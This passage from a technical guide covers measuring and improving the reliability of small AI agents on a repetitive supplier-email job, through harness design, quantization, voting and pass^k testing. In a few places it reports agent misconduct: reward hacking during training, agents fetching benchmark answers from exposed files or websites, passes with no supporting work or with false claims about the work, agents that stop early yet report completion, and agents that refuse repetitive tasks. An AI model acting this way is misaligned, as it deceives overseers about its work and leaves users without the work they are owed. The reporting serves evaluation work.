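The first prediction passes the 98.2 percent target easily and the other two miss it badly. None of them should be used to make decisions about the email job, since METR's tasks are mostly software work. Even for software, the two horizons leave the success rate on short tasks very uncertain. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

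In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant-rate model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the failure rate of every AI model fell as a task went on. Ord also noted that the Weibull fit put the 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic figure, and that the data couldn't show which was right.

A falling failure rate seems to contradict the experiments in which models became less accurate as they went on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that METR's curves can't show whether the failure rate really falls during a task, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the rest a half-life of a thousand. Average success is about 75 percent on ten-minute tasks, 52 percent on forty-minute tasks and 47 percent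 on eighty-minute tasks. The failure rate within each task never changes, but the decline in average success slows because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at forty minutes.

METR's data contain this kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to account for differences between tasks that the average hides, and found no clear case of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. That conclusion depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that repeated runs fail independently, and results from the newer data are less consistent.

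Evidence on small models is limited. METR's updates up to May 2026 mainly cover the most capable models and predate GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember. *Think Fast* (2026) tested small downloadable models answering without written reasoning. The 50 percent horizon was about 3 seconds for Llama 3.2 1B and just over a minute for Gemma 4 31B, which matched models more than thirty times its size. These figures aren't comparable with METR's, because METR's agents can reason, use tools and correct themselves.

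METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, 500 emails that each take a clerk two minutes are a two-minute task done 500 times, not a 17-hour task, provided the harness starts a new conversation for each email. If the harness kept all 500 in one conversation, a mistake on the third email would still be in the context when the model reached the four-hundredth.

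### How long runs break

Loss of state is the hardest of the common failures to see from outside. The model no longer has an accurate record of what it has done or found, but continues as if it did. Sinha and colleagues quote a description of a failed run in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, in which the agent's later notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had seen there. In the email job, the model might compare two similar orders at step 5, choose the right one, and then write the new date to the other at step 8, and the update would look normal. Clear labels may help. In *Staying on Task*, models did better on numbered rows in shuffled order than on unnumbered rows in their original order, apparently because a number gives the model something fixed to look up.

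Loops are easier to catch. In WebShop, a simulated online store, one agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of finishing. Sinha and colleagues searched notes on failed runs for this kind of repeated mistake. They estimated that a pattern resembling self-conditioning appeared in 20 percent of failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent in WebShop and 48 percent in ALFWorld, but they caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. METR reported in its original paper that newer models were much better than GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

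A malformed tool call is a request that the harness can't read, perhaps because a bracket or a required value is missing. Mittal found unreadable output in 21 percent of runs, and more often in longer ones. If 1 percent of calls are malformed, about 8 percent of eight-call runs will contain at least one. Yagubyan (2026) dropped Claude Haiku 3.5, an older small model, from the main comparison in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* because more than 15 percent of its tool-call responses were malformed. A harness can at least detect these errors and ask the model to try again.

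A model can write a readable call but send it to the wrong tool. Yagubyan ran 19 office tasks ten times each with six models. When a model used nearly the same tools in the same order every time, 90 percent of its runs were correct, compared with 61 percent when the sequence varied more. Differences in what the model typed into the tools, such as the wording of a search, were not clearly linked to failure. What the model types matters more in the email job, because an order number with one wrong digit may belong to another customer. Yagubyan also found that 60 percent of differences between repeated runs began in the first two steps. But most of the tasks needed only two or three calls, so this finding is little help in predicting where an eight-step run would go wrong.

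Some runs end before the work is done. In the pilot runs for *Staying on Task*, commercial models often refused the repetitive work, stopped partway through or asked for clarification, so the study left them out of its comparisons. Nobody is available to answer questions during an unsupervised run, so the harness has to treat a question as an unfinished run. It is more dangerous when the model stops early but reports that it has finished. For example, if an email asks to move one order and cancel another, the model might update only the first and report the job as complete. The database would then contain the correct change to the first order, but nothing to show that the cancellation is missing.

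A model can also keep working after it should have stopped. It may recheck a correct answer until it runs out of context, as the Gemma3 models did, or go on to update a second order that the email never mentioned. A limit on the number of calls eventually stops the rechecking, but it may not prevent the second update, which takes only one more call.

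## Preparing the model and the software around it

To reach its target, the email job needs a model that gets almost 99.8 percent of steps right, or a harness that repairs most of the errors. A firm can choose a model with suitable training, set its reasoning effort, fine-tune it on supplier emails, or compress it to fit cheaper hardware. It can also build the harness so that the model makes fewer decisions and its bad decisions do less harm.

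### Training for multi-step work

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes complete runs, including its tool requests, and the student learns to predict that text. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the technical notes for the downloadable model, names the larger Muse Spark as Muse Glimmer's teacher.

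A good teacher model makes few of the mistakes that its student will make, so a student trained on the teacher's runs gets little practice at recovering from them. On-policy distillation tries to fix this by having the student attempt the task while the teacher scores each token the student writes. The Indian Express reports that Meta combined this method with supervised fine-tuning (training on examples with known good answers) and reinforcement learning.

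In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, such as whether code runs correctly, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This method doesn't need a teacher that can already do the task, but it rewards anything that passes the check, even if the model hasn't done the task as intended. Liquid AI found an example of this problem, known as reward hacking, while training LFM2.5-24B-A2B, when the model searched for finished answers.

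After general training, Liquid AI trained that model in five more stages. It fine-tuned the model on examples, trained specialist teachers, distilled them into the model in two rounds (the second on agent tasks), and finished with reinforcement learning inside working harnesses such as OpenClaw. Liquid AI doesn't report how much each stage improved the model.

The model's results vary by task. In Liquid AI's own tests, it scored 27.7 on AutomationBench, more than three times the score of the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But it scored 51 to Qwen's 66 on SWE-Bench Verified, a software repair test, and only 8 on τ³-Bench Banking, a customer service test. Muse Glimmer scored 23.5 on τ³-Bench Banking in Meta's tests, which may have used different settings. A firm can't assume that a model trained for agent work will be reliable at its particular job.

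### Reasoning effort

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its answer, and that text becomes part of the context for the answer. This helps with some decisions but not others. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), 16 small models received the correct answer and judged whether another model's solution was correct. Thirteen of them could judge either in ten tokens or with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

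Eight of the 13 models judged general questions better with reasoning, but eight judged mathematics better with the ten-token verdict. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B from 71 to 95 percent on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Long reasoning helped less on mathematics because a judge that is given the correct number mostly has to compare two numbers.

Developers should therefore test reasoning settings separately for each kind of step in the email job. Copying an order number probably needs little reasoning. More reasoning may help the model work out which order is late when a supplier with two open orders writes that "it" will be late.

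Muse Glimmer has four reasoning levels and no way to switch reasoning off. Meta recommends the top two levels for agent work but warns that when a reply runs out of context, the server returns no answer and no error message. The server divides its context among simultaneous requests. In Meta's sample settings, four requests share 131,072 tokens, so each gets 32,768. The harness should treat an empty reply as a failed step, or the night's log may show an email as processed when nothing happened.

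### Fine-tuning on one job

A firm can also train a downloadable model on its own work. The strongest evidence that this helps is Podstawski's experiment, in which two tiny models could complete graph tasks only after training on them. The training used about 22,000 example steps, which the email job would produce from 2,750 emails, less than six nights' work.

The firm could use past emails, and the updates clerks made from them, as training examples. If clerks got 1 percent of those updates wrong, the examples would contain the same errors, so someone should check at least the unusual examples. The firm should also keep some recent emails out of the training set for testing. A model that does well on those emails may still do worse on emails from a new supplier who writes differently.

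### Compressing the weights

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding each parameter to one of a small set of values. Four bits allow 16 values, which most methods scale separately for each small group of parameters. Meta offers two versions of Muse Glimmer at roughly 4 bits. It reports an average loss across 15 benchmarks of 1.0 percent for the 16.8-gigabyte version and 0.2 percent for the 19.7-gigabyte version.

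NVIDIA (2026) made another version, which averages 6.6 bits per parameter. It scored 47.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, compared with the original's 45.2. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 83.0, compared with the original's 83.8. NVIDIA warns that the gains may be noise, and the same caution applies to small losses. But in the email job, a loss of half a percentage point means two or three more failures a night.

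A benchmark's final score can also hide damage. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested models on simulated customer service tasks with weights stored at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The table gives their results on the phone company tasks, with 456 attempts per version. An "unavailable tool" is one that wasn't on the agent's list, usually because only the customer could use it.

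| Model | Task score, 16-bit | Task score, 4-bit | Calls to unavailable tools, 16-bit | Calls to unavailable tools, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

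None of the changes in task score was statistically significant, but the share of calls to unavailable tools doubled in Gemma-4-31B and also rose significantly in Qwen-3.5-27B. Compression made existing kinds of mistakes more frequent and created almost no new kinds. At 8 bits, the rate of calls to unavailable tools didn't rise noticeably in any model.

Gemma-4-31B kept its score after compression because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per attempt and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Compression could therefore do much more harm in a harness that allows fewer failed calls than the benchmark score suggests.

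Other results also vary with the task. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit compression reduced performance by 1 to 3 percent on tool use but by 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that compressed coding agents can keep their final accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a test of three models in Polish, found only one general rule, never to go below 3 bits for agent work.

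The effect of compressing a model can depend on the wording of the prompt. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared how 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two older models recovered from temporary tool failures. Across five prompts, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 50 points worse to 35 points better. A firm should test the exact compressed version and prompt it plans to use, and count failed calls as well as wrong results.

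### Giving the model fewer decisions

The harness should split the job into short steps and make a separate call to the model for each. The call that matches an email to an order, for example, should include the email and the candidate orders but leave out the model's earlier reasoning, which may contain mistakes.

Splitting a task into steps won't make a model reliable if it fails at the individual steps. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer work, found that GPT-5.4-nano and two 7-billion-parameter models struggled even with single operations.

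The harness can also force each answer into a fixed format by blocking any token that would break it. The model then can't omit a field or write a paragraph where a date belongs, although the date may still be wrong. The format should allow "not stated" as an answer, because otherwise the model has to invent an order number when an email doesn't give one.

Ordinary code should do anything that follows an exact rule, including arithmetic and database lookups. If a supplier writes "a week later than planned", the model can extract "seven days" and leave the code to calculate the date. The email job might divide its eight steps like this:

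| Step | Who does it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Open the message | Code | The message isn't empty |
| Decide whether it concerns an order | Model | The answer is yes, no or unclear |
| Extract the supplier and order number | Model | The order number appears in the email |
| Search the order database | Code | The search returned without an error |
| Pick the matching order | Model | The order is open and belongs to this supplier |
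| Extract what has changed | Model | Dates are in the future and quantities are plausible |
| Compare with the existing record | Code | The old value hasn't changed since the search |
| Write the update | Code | Only permitted fields change |

The model now makes four decisions per email instead of eight. At 98 percent accuracy per decision, the run success rate rises from 85 to 92 percent. A 98.2 percent run success rate now requires no more than one error in about 220 decisions, instead of one in about 440. The real gain may be smaller, because the model was probably already most accurate on the decisions that moved to code.

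### Checks, retries and limits

The harness should run the checks in the table, called validators, before it writes anything. A good check cuts the cost of a failure from $40 to $2 by flagging it when it would otherwise go unnoticed. But simple rules mainly catch impossible values. If a supplier has two open orders and the model picks the wrong one, the update passes every check in the table.

A second model might catch some of those errors. The best judge that Laddha and colleagues tested, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was right 89.6 percent of the time. If it were that accurate on both good and bad updates in the email job, it would catch about 13 of the 15 nightly failures and wrongly flag about 51 correct updates. It would probably do worse there, because it wouldn't have the correct answer to compare with, as it did in the tests.

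If a check fails, the harness can return the error message and ask the model to try again. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking the model to diagnose each failed call and issue a corrected one, up to three times. This removed the damage that compression had done to Gemma-4-31B, but it didn't raise the scores of the undamaged models. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, one retry after a malformed step raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 45 to 57 percent but had no effect on an 11-billion-parameter model at 8 or 3 bits.

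The error message needs careful wording. If it states only that the date must be after 3 March, the model may supply any later date. A request to quote the sentence containing the date makes guessing less likely. The harness must also avoid repeating an update that has already gone through. Setting a delivery date twice does no harm, but adding 50 units twice puts an extra 50 in the order.

Finally, the harness needs limits on calls, time and reply length. Because a flagged failure does much less harm than a silent one, the email job can give up early, perhaps after two failed retries. When the job reaches a limit, the harness should flag the failure and leave no partial update in the database.

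### Rules for known failures

A harness can also intervene at the points where earlier runs went wrong. Agarwal and Jain (2026) tested this in *FIRE* with three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. They read failed attempts and wrote rules for recognizable mistakes. Most of the rules insert a short instruction at the critical moment, and a few block an action.

In one common failure, the agent started a server, confirmed that it worked and finished the task, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended. The rule detects when the agent is about to finish with the server still tied to its session, and prompts the agent to restart the server in a separate session and test it again.

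The table gives the results as pass^2, the chance that two attempts at a task both succeed.

| Model | pass^2 without rules | pass^2 with rules | Tasks where a rule acted | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.6% | 54.0% | 12 of 87 | −5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.2% | 60.9% | 15 of 87 | +0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.4% | 73.6% | 81 of 87 | +47.7% |

Luna, the cheapest model, gained the least from the rules. Chance could explain its gain, since 15 tasks went better with the rules and 10 went worse. But the models had different sets of rules, and Sol's acted on far more tasks. When Agarwal and Jain gave Luna and Sol the same server rule on seven tasks, Luna's successes rose from 11 to 19 of 21 attempts and Sol's from 7 to 19. Small models may therefore benefit just as much when a rule addresses their mistakes.

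A further experiment with Terra tested whether the rules helped because of their content or only because they interrupted the work. On 14 tasks that the rules covered, 17 of 28 attempts succeeded with the rules, compared with 11 of 28 without them. Generic messages at the same moments produced 10 successes, and a standing instruction to verify the work produced 11. This is good evidence that specific instructions work better than general advice to be careful, although the sample is small and the tasks came from the set used to develop the rules. Agarwal and Jain also have a financial interest in the result because they co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that applied the rules.

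Suppose a clerk in the email job finds that the model often handles only the first of two requests in an email. Before the model finishes, the harness could check the email for a second order number and, if there is one, prompt the model to handle that order too. This method can't prevent the first few failures of each kind, because a clerk has to notice the pattern first.

### Voting

The harness can also run the model three times and accept the majority answer. If each attempt is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

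0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If each attempt is right 97 percent of the time, the majority of three attempts would be right 99.7 percent of the time. The email job would then have one or two failures a night instead of 15, and the model fees would rise only from $1.80 to $5.40.

The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. Suppose 10 of the 15 failures come from emails that the model misreads in the same way every time. Voting can fix only the other five, so the success rate can't rise above about 98 percent, just short of the target.

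*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If *N* votes have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, three votes are worth 1.5, and even a thousand are worth less than two.

Combining answers from different models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Laddha and colleagues found that the best group of three judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best judge alone, and that letting judges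 debate made them less accurate.

Votes may be more useful for deciding which cases to flag. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyzed 174,384 votes from 28 models. Choosing how many votes to require based on how serious each kind of error is reduced losses by about 16 percent compared with a simple majority. The email job could apply an update only when all three attempts agree, and send the rest to a clerk. Errors that all three attempts share would still get through.

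### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues report the most striking result for voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used GPT-4.1-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

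Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The harness kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and its errors all go to one alternative, the chance that the right answer gets ahead by *k* votes is

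1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error if it doesn't use voting. If an answer must lead by three votes before the system accepts it, the chance rises to about 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the experiment, the system completed the entire solution without an error.

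Meyerson and colleagues also discarded malformed answers and any answer longer than 750 tokens. Accuracy fell to around 90 percent once a reply passed about 700 tokens. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, and discarding suspect answers reduced that number. Forcing a model to answer in a fixed format can therefore remove a sign that it is confused.

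The method did much worse on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that with 13 pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't complete the puzzle one isolated move at a time, even with voting, although the solution takes only 195 moves. On a few hard moves the model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. It could solve the puzzle when it worked several moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, which gave it a chance to correct those errors.

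Order numbers and dates in supplier emails have exact values, like the moves in the Towers of Hanoi, so a harness can count matching votes. Processing an email is also a far shorter task than solving the puzzle.

In the Towers of Hanoi, every move follows from a known position by a rule in the prompt, but an email may omit the order number, refer to a phone call, or contain a mistake, and the database may be wrong too. Such emails are more like the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, except that looking ahead won't supply the missing information. Office work can also be harder to undo. *OS-Marathon* found that one misplaced paste could ruin a spreadsheet, so the harness should collect its votes before it changes anything. If a supplier with two orders due in March writes only about "the March order", more votes will show which order the model picks most often, which may not be the one the supplier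 meant.

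## Measuring success over repeated runs

A vendor's benchmark score doesn't show whether the email job will reach its target of 98.2 percent. To find out, the firm has to test its planned model and harness on its own emails and compare the results with correct answers. It should also run some emails through several times, because the model may get an email wrong after handling it correctly on an earlier run.

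### Building the test

The test emails should be a random sample of those that arrive over several weeks. A clerk who picks typical emails by hand will probably leave out the confusing ones, which cause many of the failures. The sample must exclude emails that the firm used for fine-tuning or for writing the harness's rules.

For each email, the firm needs a copy of the database as it was before the email arrived and a record of how it should look afterward. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, works this way. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the target. Comparing the whole database also catches a run that sets the right date but changes a second order. The model's final message is much less useful for judging success. When Yagubyan ran the same office tasks repeatedly, fewer than 5 percent of the final messages matched word for word.

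A check of the final state can still miss a violation, because the model might change a supplier's bank details and then change them back. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergencies in a simulated cockpit. A run counted as a success only if the model met every goal and never broke a safety rule, so a run with a violation failed even if the model later undid it. In 20 of the 1,604 failed runs, the model met every goal but broke a rule. In the email job, the harness can log every tool request, and the grader can fail any run whose log contains a forbidden one.

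The test should use all of the nightly job's settings, including the number of retries and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Repeated runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, partly because a server's arithmetic changes slightly with its load.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make a model more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* with three downloadable models on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, using software that removed the effect of server load. The chance that all three runs of a task succeeded rose from 12.5 to 18 percent for OpenCUA and from 15 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22 to 17 percent for a Qwen model.

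### Checking the grader

The grader is the program that compares each result with the correct answer, and its errors limit what a test can show. If 2 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98 percent and misses the target. If the firm used its clerks' past updates as the reference answers, and clerks got 1 percent of them wrong, as assumed earlier, a test of 300 emails would contain about three wrong answers.

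Published benchmarks can contain many faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier work by Cuadron and colleagues had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. Models scored much higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. The review found errors in 68, and BIRD's November 2025 update left 47 of those unchanged.

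Yuan and colleagues checked their grader with two simple programs. The one that did nothing had to score zero, and the one that followed a known solution had to score full marks with no violations. In the email job, a program that does nothing would score above zero, because some emails need no update. If 200 of the 500 emails need no update and the model leaves all of them alone, it can reach 98.2 percent overall while getting only 97 percent of the real updates right. The firm should report accuracy separately for emails that need an update and emails that don't.

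People should also read some of the results. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that a manual review of 580 agent tasks found 101 that needed correction. A person then completed selected tasks that every model had failed, showing that they were possible. For the email job, a clerk should read every run that the grader marks as a failure and a sample of those it marks as correct. The sample matters if the firm fine-tuned the model on the clerks' updates, since the model may have learned the same mistakes the answers contain.

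The correct answers must be out of the model's reach. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results of Rabanser and colleagues, describes three ways agents could reach the answers to GAIA, a test of general assistants. One was a file in a directory the agent could open. In many cases, agents also went straight to a website that had a copy of the answers. The team closed these gaps before publishing its final results. The email test has a similar weakness if it uses today's database, which already contains the clerk's update.

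A model can also give a correct answer without doing the work. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, audited five models on tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. When they reran the graders on the saved output, between two and nine recorded passes per model came out as failures. They also traced where the answers came from and found no visible work supporting the answer in one of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21.

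Sediqin and colleagues then applied four checks to 84 passes: whether the grader confirmed the result, whether visible work supported the answer, whether the model had made a serious false claim about its work, and whether five further runs agreed with one another. Only 19 passes cleared all four. Two of the checks relied partly on another model's judgment, but even without those two, only 34 passes remained.

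In the email job, this can happen when a supplier confirms the existing delivery date. A model that copies the date from the database without reading the email would pass. The test therefore needs enough emails in which the date changes.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe how a model does over repeated runs of one task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. To estimate them, a tester runs the task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Then

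pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of choices that contain only failures. The second formula gives the share that contain only successes. If the runs are independent, both estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average.

If a model gets an email right in 8 of 10 runs, then

pass^5 = C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56 / 252 = 0.22

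pass@5 is 1, because with only two failures, any five runs include at least three successes. The same ten runs therefore look perfect by one measure and poor by the other.

Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates pass^5 on average. In this case, it gives 0.33. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used the same method for 20 runs. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on 44 of 507 tasks, or 8.7 percent, but the paper reported a pass^20 of 11.75 percent. Its other pass^20 figures are probably somewhat high too.

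For a whole test, the tester calculates pass^k for each task and then averages the results. The order matters because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model with an average success rate of 50 percent on two emails has an average pass^5 of about 3 percent if it has an even chance on each, but 50 percent if it always gets one right and the other wrong.

pass@k is a reasonable measure when someone can recognize the successful attempt, as a programmer can by running the code. Nobody does this for an unsupervised email, so pass@k says little about the job unless the harness has a validator that can pick out the right answer. pass^k fits work that recurs. If a supplier sends an email in the same confusing format every weekday, pass^5 estimates the chance that the model gets through a whole week without misreading it.

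The job processes each email once, so the firm's nightly loss depends on pass^1, the average success rate across runs. The repeated runs show how many failures voting could fix.

### How large the gap is

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task with the Agent S3 harness. It solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once but only about 36 percent all ten times. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of those all five times. The other 12 passed in some runs and failed in others, so a single run could have counted any of them as solved.

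The table adds results from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, whose 507 tasks involve changing business records. It also includes *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests staged data analysis, and *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tests engineering code. Rows with different values of *k* aren't comparable, because more attempts widen the gap.

| Source | Model | k | pass@k | pass^k |
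|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-5 | 10 | about 78% | about 36% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 54.2% | 31.2% |
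| *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 96.5% | 77.1% |

Qwen3.8-27B is the closest of these to a model the firm might run on its own hardware. It completed nearly nine in ten tasks at least once, but only about one in ten dependably. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20 in that study, 47.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by pass^20, so a firm that chose by average success would have ranked the models differently.

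In the cockpit tests, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of runs and passed 53.4 percent of tasks in all three runs (its pass^3). If every task had been equally hard, its pass^3 would have been 38 percent, so many of the failures came from the same tasks. But across all 12 models, 31 percent of model-task pairs had both successes and failures in three runs. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash each succeeded in about 59 percent of runs, yet pass^3 was 50.7 percent for Qwen3.7-max and 42.5 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

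Yuan and colleagues also looked at the steps that models left out when they failed. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps were ones the same model had carried out in another run of the same task. The models had no emergency checklist to consult. These failures therefore come more from applying knowledge inconsistently than from lacking it, which is another reason to have the harness track the steps in the email job.

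Vague instructions cause some of the variation. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state exactly what the grader required, pass^3 rose from 45 to 58 percent for GPT-5 and from 61 to 67 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Yagubyan's tests, models' tool inputs matched less often between runs when the request was vague. If an email gives both a shipping date and an arrival date, the prompt should state which one to record. Otherwise the model may record different dates on different nights, and the resulting failures will count against the model even though the instructions caused them.

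### Consistency scores

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure consistency separately from success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models ranged from small ones such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 sound τ-bench tasks five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. Further tests covered reworded requests, tool faults, rule violations and the models' confidence.

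Their measure of outcome consistency starts with the share of runs that succeed on each task, *p*. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The formula in the first preprint mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so those scores aren't comparable with the final ones.

Trajectory consistency compares the agent's actions in each pair of runs. One part compares the mix of actions, such as how often the agent searched or wrote to a file. The other part compares their order. It counts the fewest actions that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. If the agent searches, reads and writes in one run, and searches twice before reading and writing in another,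 the sequences differ by one action in four, so the order score is 0.75.

Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between successful runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation by the mean. The score is e raised to the negative of the average ratio. If each standard deviation is 30 percent of its mean, the score is 0.74.

Outcome consistency was low across the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Yagubyan similarly found that GPT-4.1-mini chose its tools about as consistently as the larger GPT-4.1. Its inputs to those tools matched across runs more often, but the difference was within the margin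 of error.

Some of the small models' consistency may be consistent failure, because a model that fails every run of every task has an outcome consistency of 1. On Princeton's tracker, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7 percent, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. That is close to the 0.81 of an agent with 79.1 percent accuracy and well above the 0.55 of one with 50.3 percent. The formula produces some of this pattern. An agent that succeeds 16.7 percent of the time can't score below 0.44, however erratic it is, while an agent that succeeds half the time can score zero.

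Counting the tasks an agent solves in all, some, or none of its runs is more informative than outcome consistency alone. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks in all eight runs, 35 in some, and 83 in none. Its outcome consistency was therefore at least 0.73, though it failed about 80 percent of its runs.

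The firm can sort its test emails in the same way. If the model never handles a certain kind of email correctly, the harness should send that kind to a clerk. If the model is right most of the time, voting may help. Emails that it handles correctly in every run still need some caution, because a model that gets an email right 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of getting it right in all five runs.

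### How many emails to test

To estimate the run success rate itself, the firm needs many different emails. Suppose a test of *n* independent runs has no failures. A model with a true success rate of *p* would achieve this with probability *pⁿ*. If that probability is below 5 percent, the result supports a success rate of at least *p* at 95 percent confidence. The smallest number of runs is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up

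This gives 99 runs for a success rate of 97 percent and 299 for 99 percent. If any run fails, the test needs more runs.

| Success rate to support | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99 | 157 | 208 |
| 98.2% | 165 | 262 | 348 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

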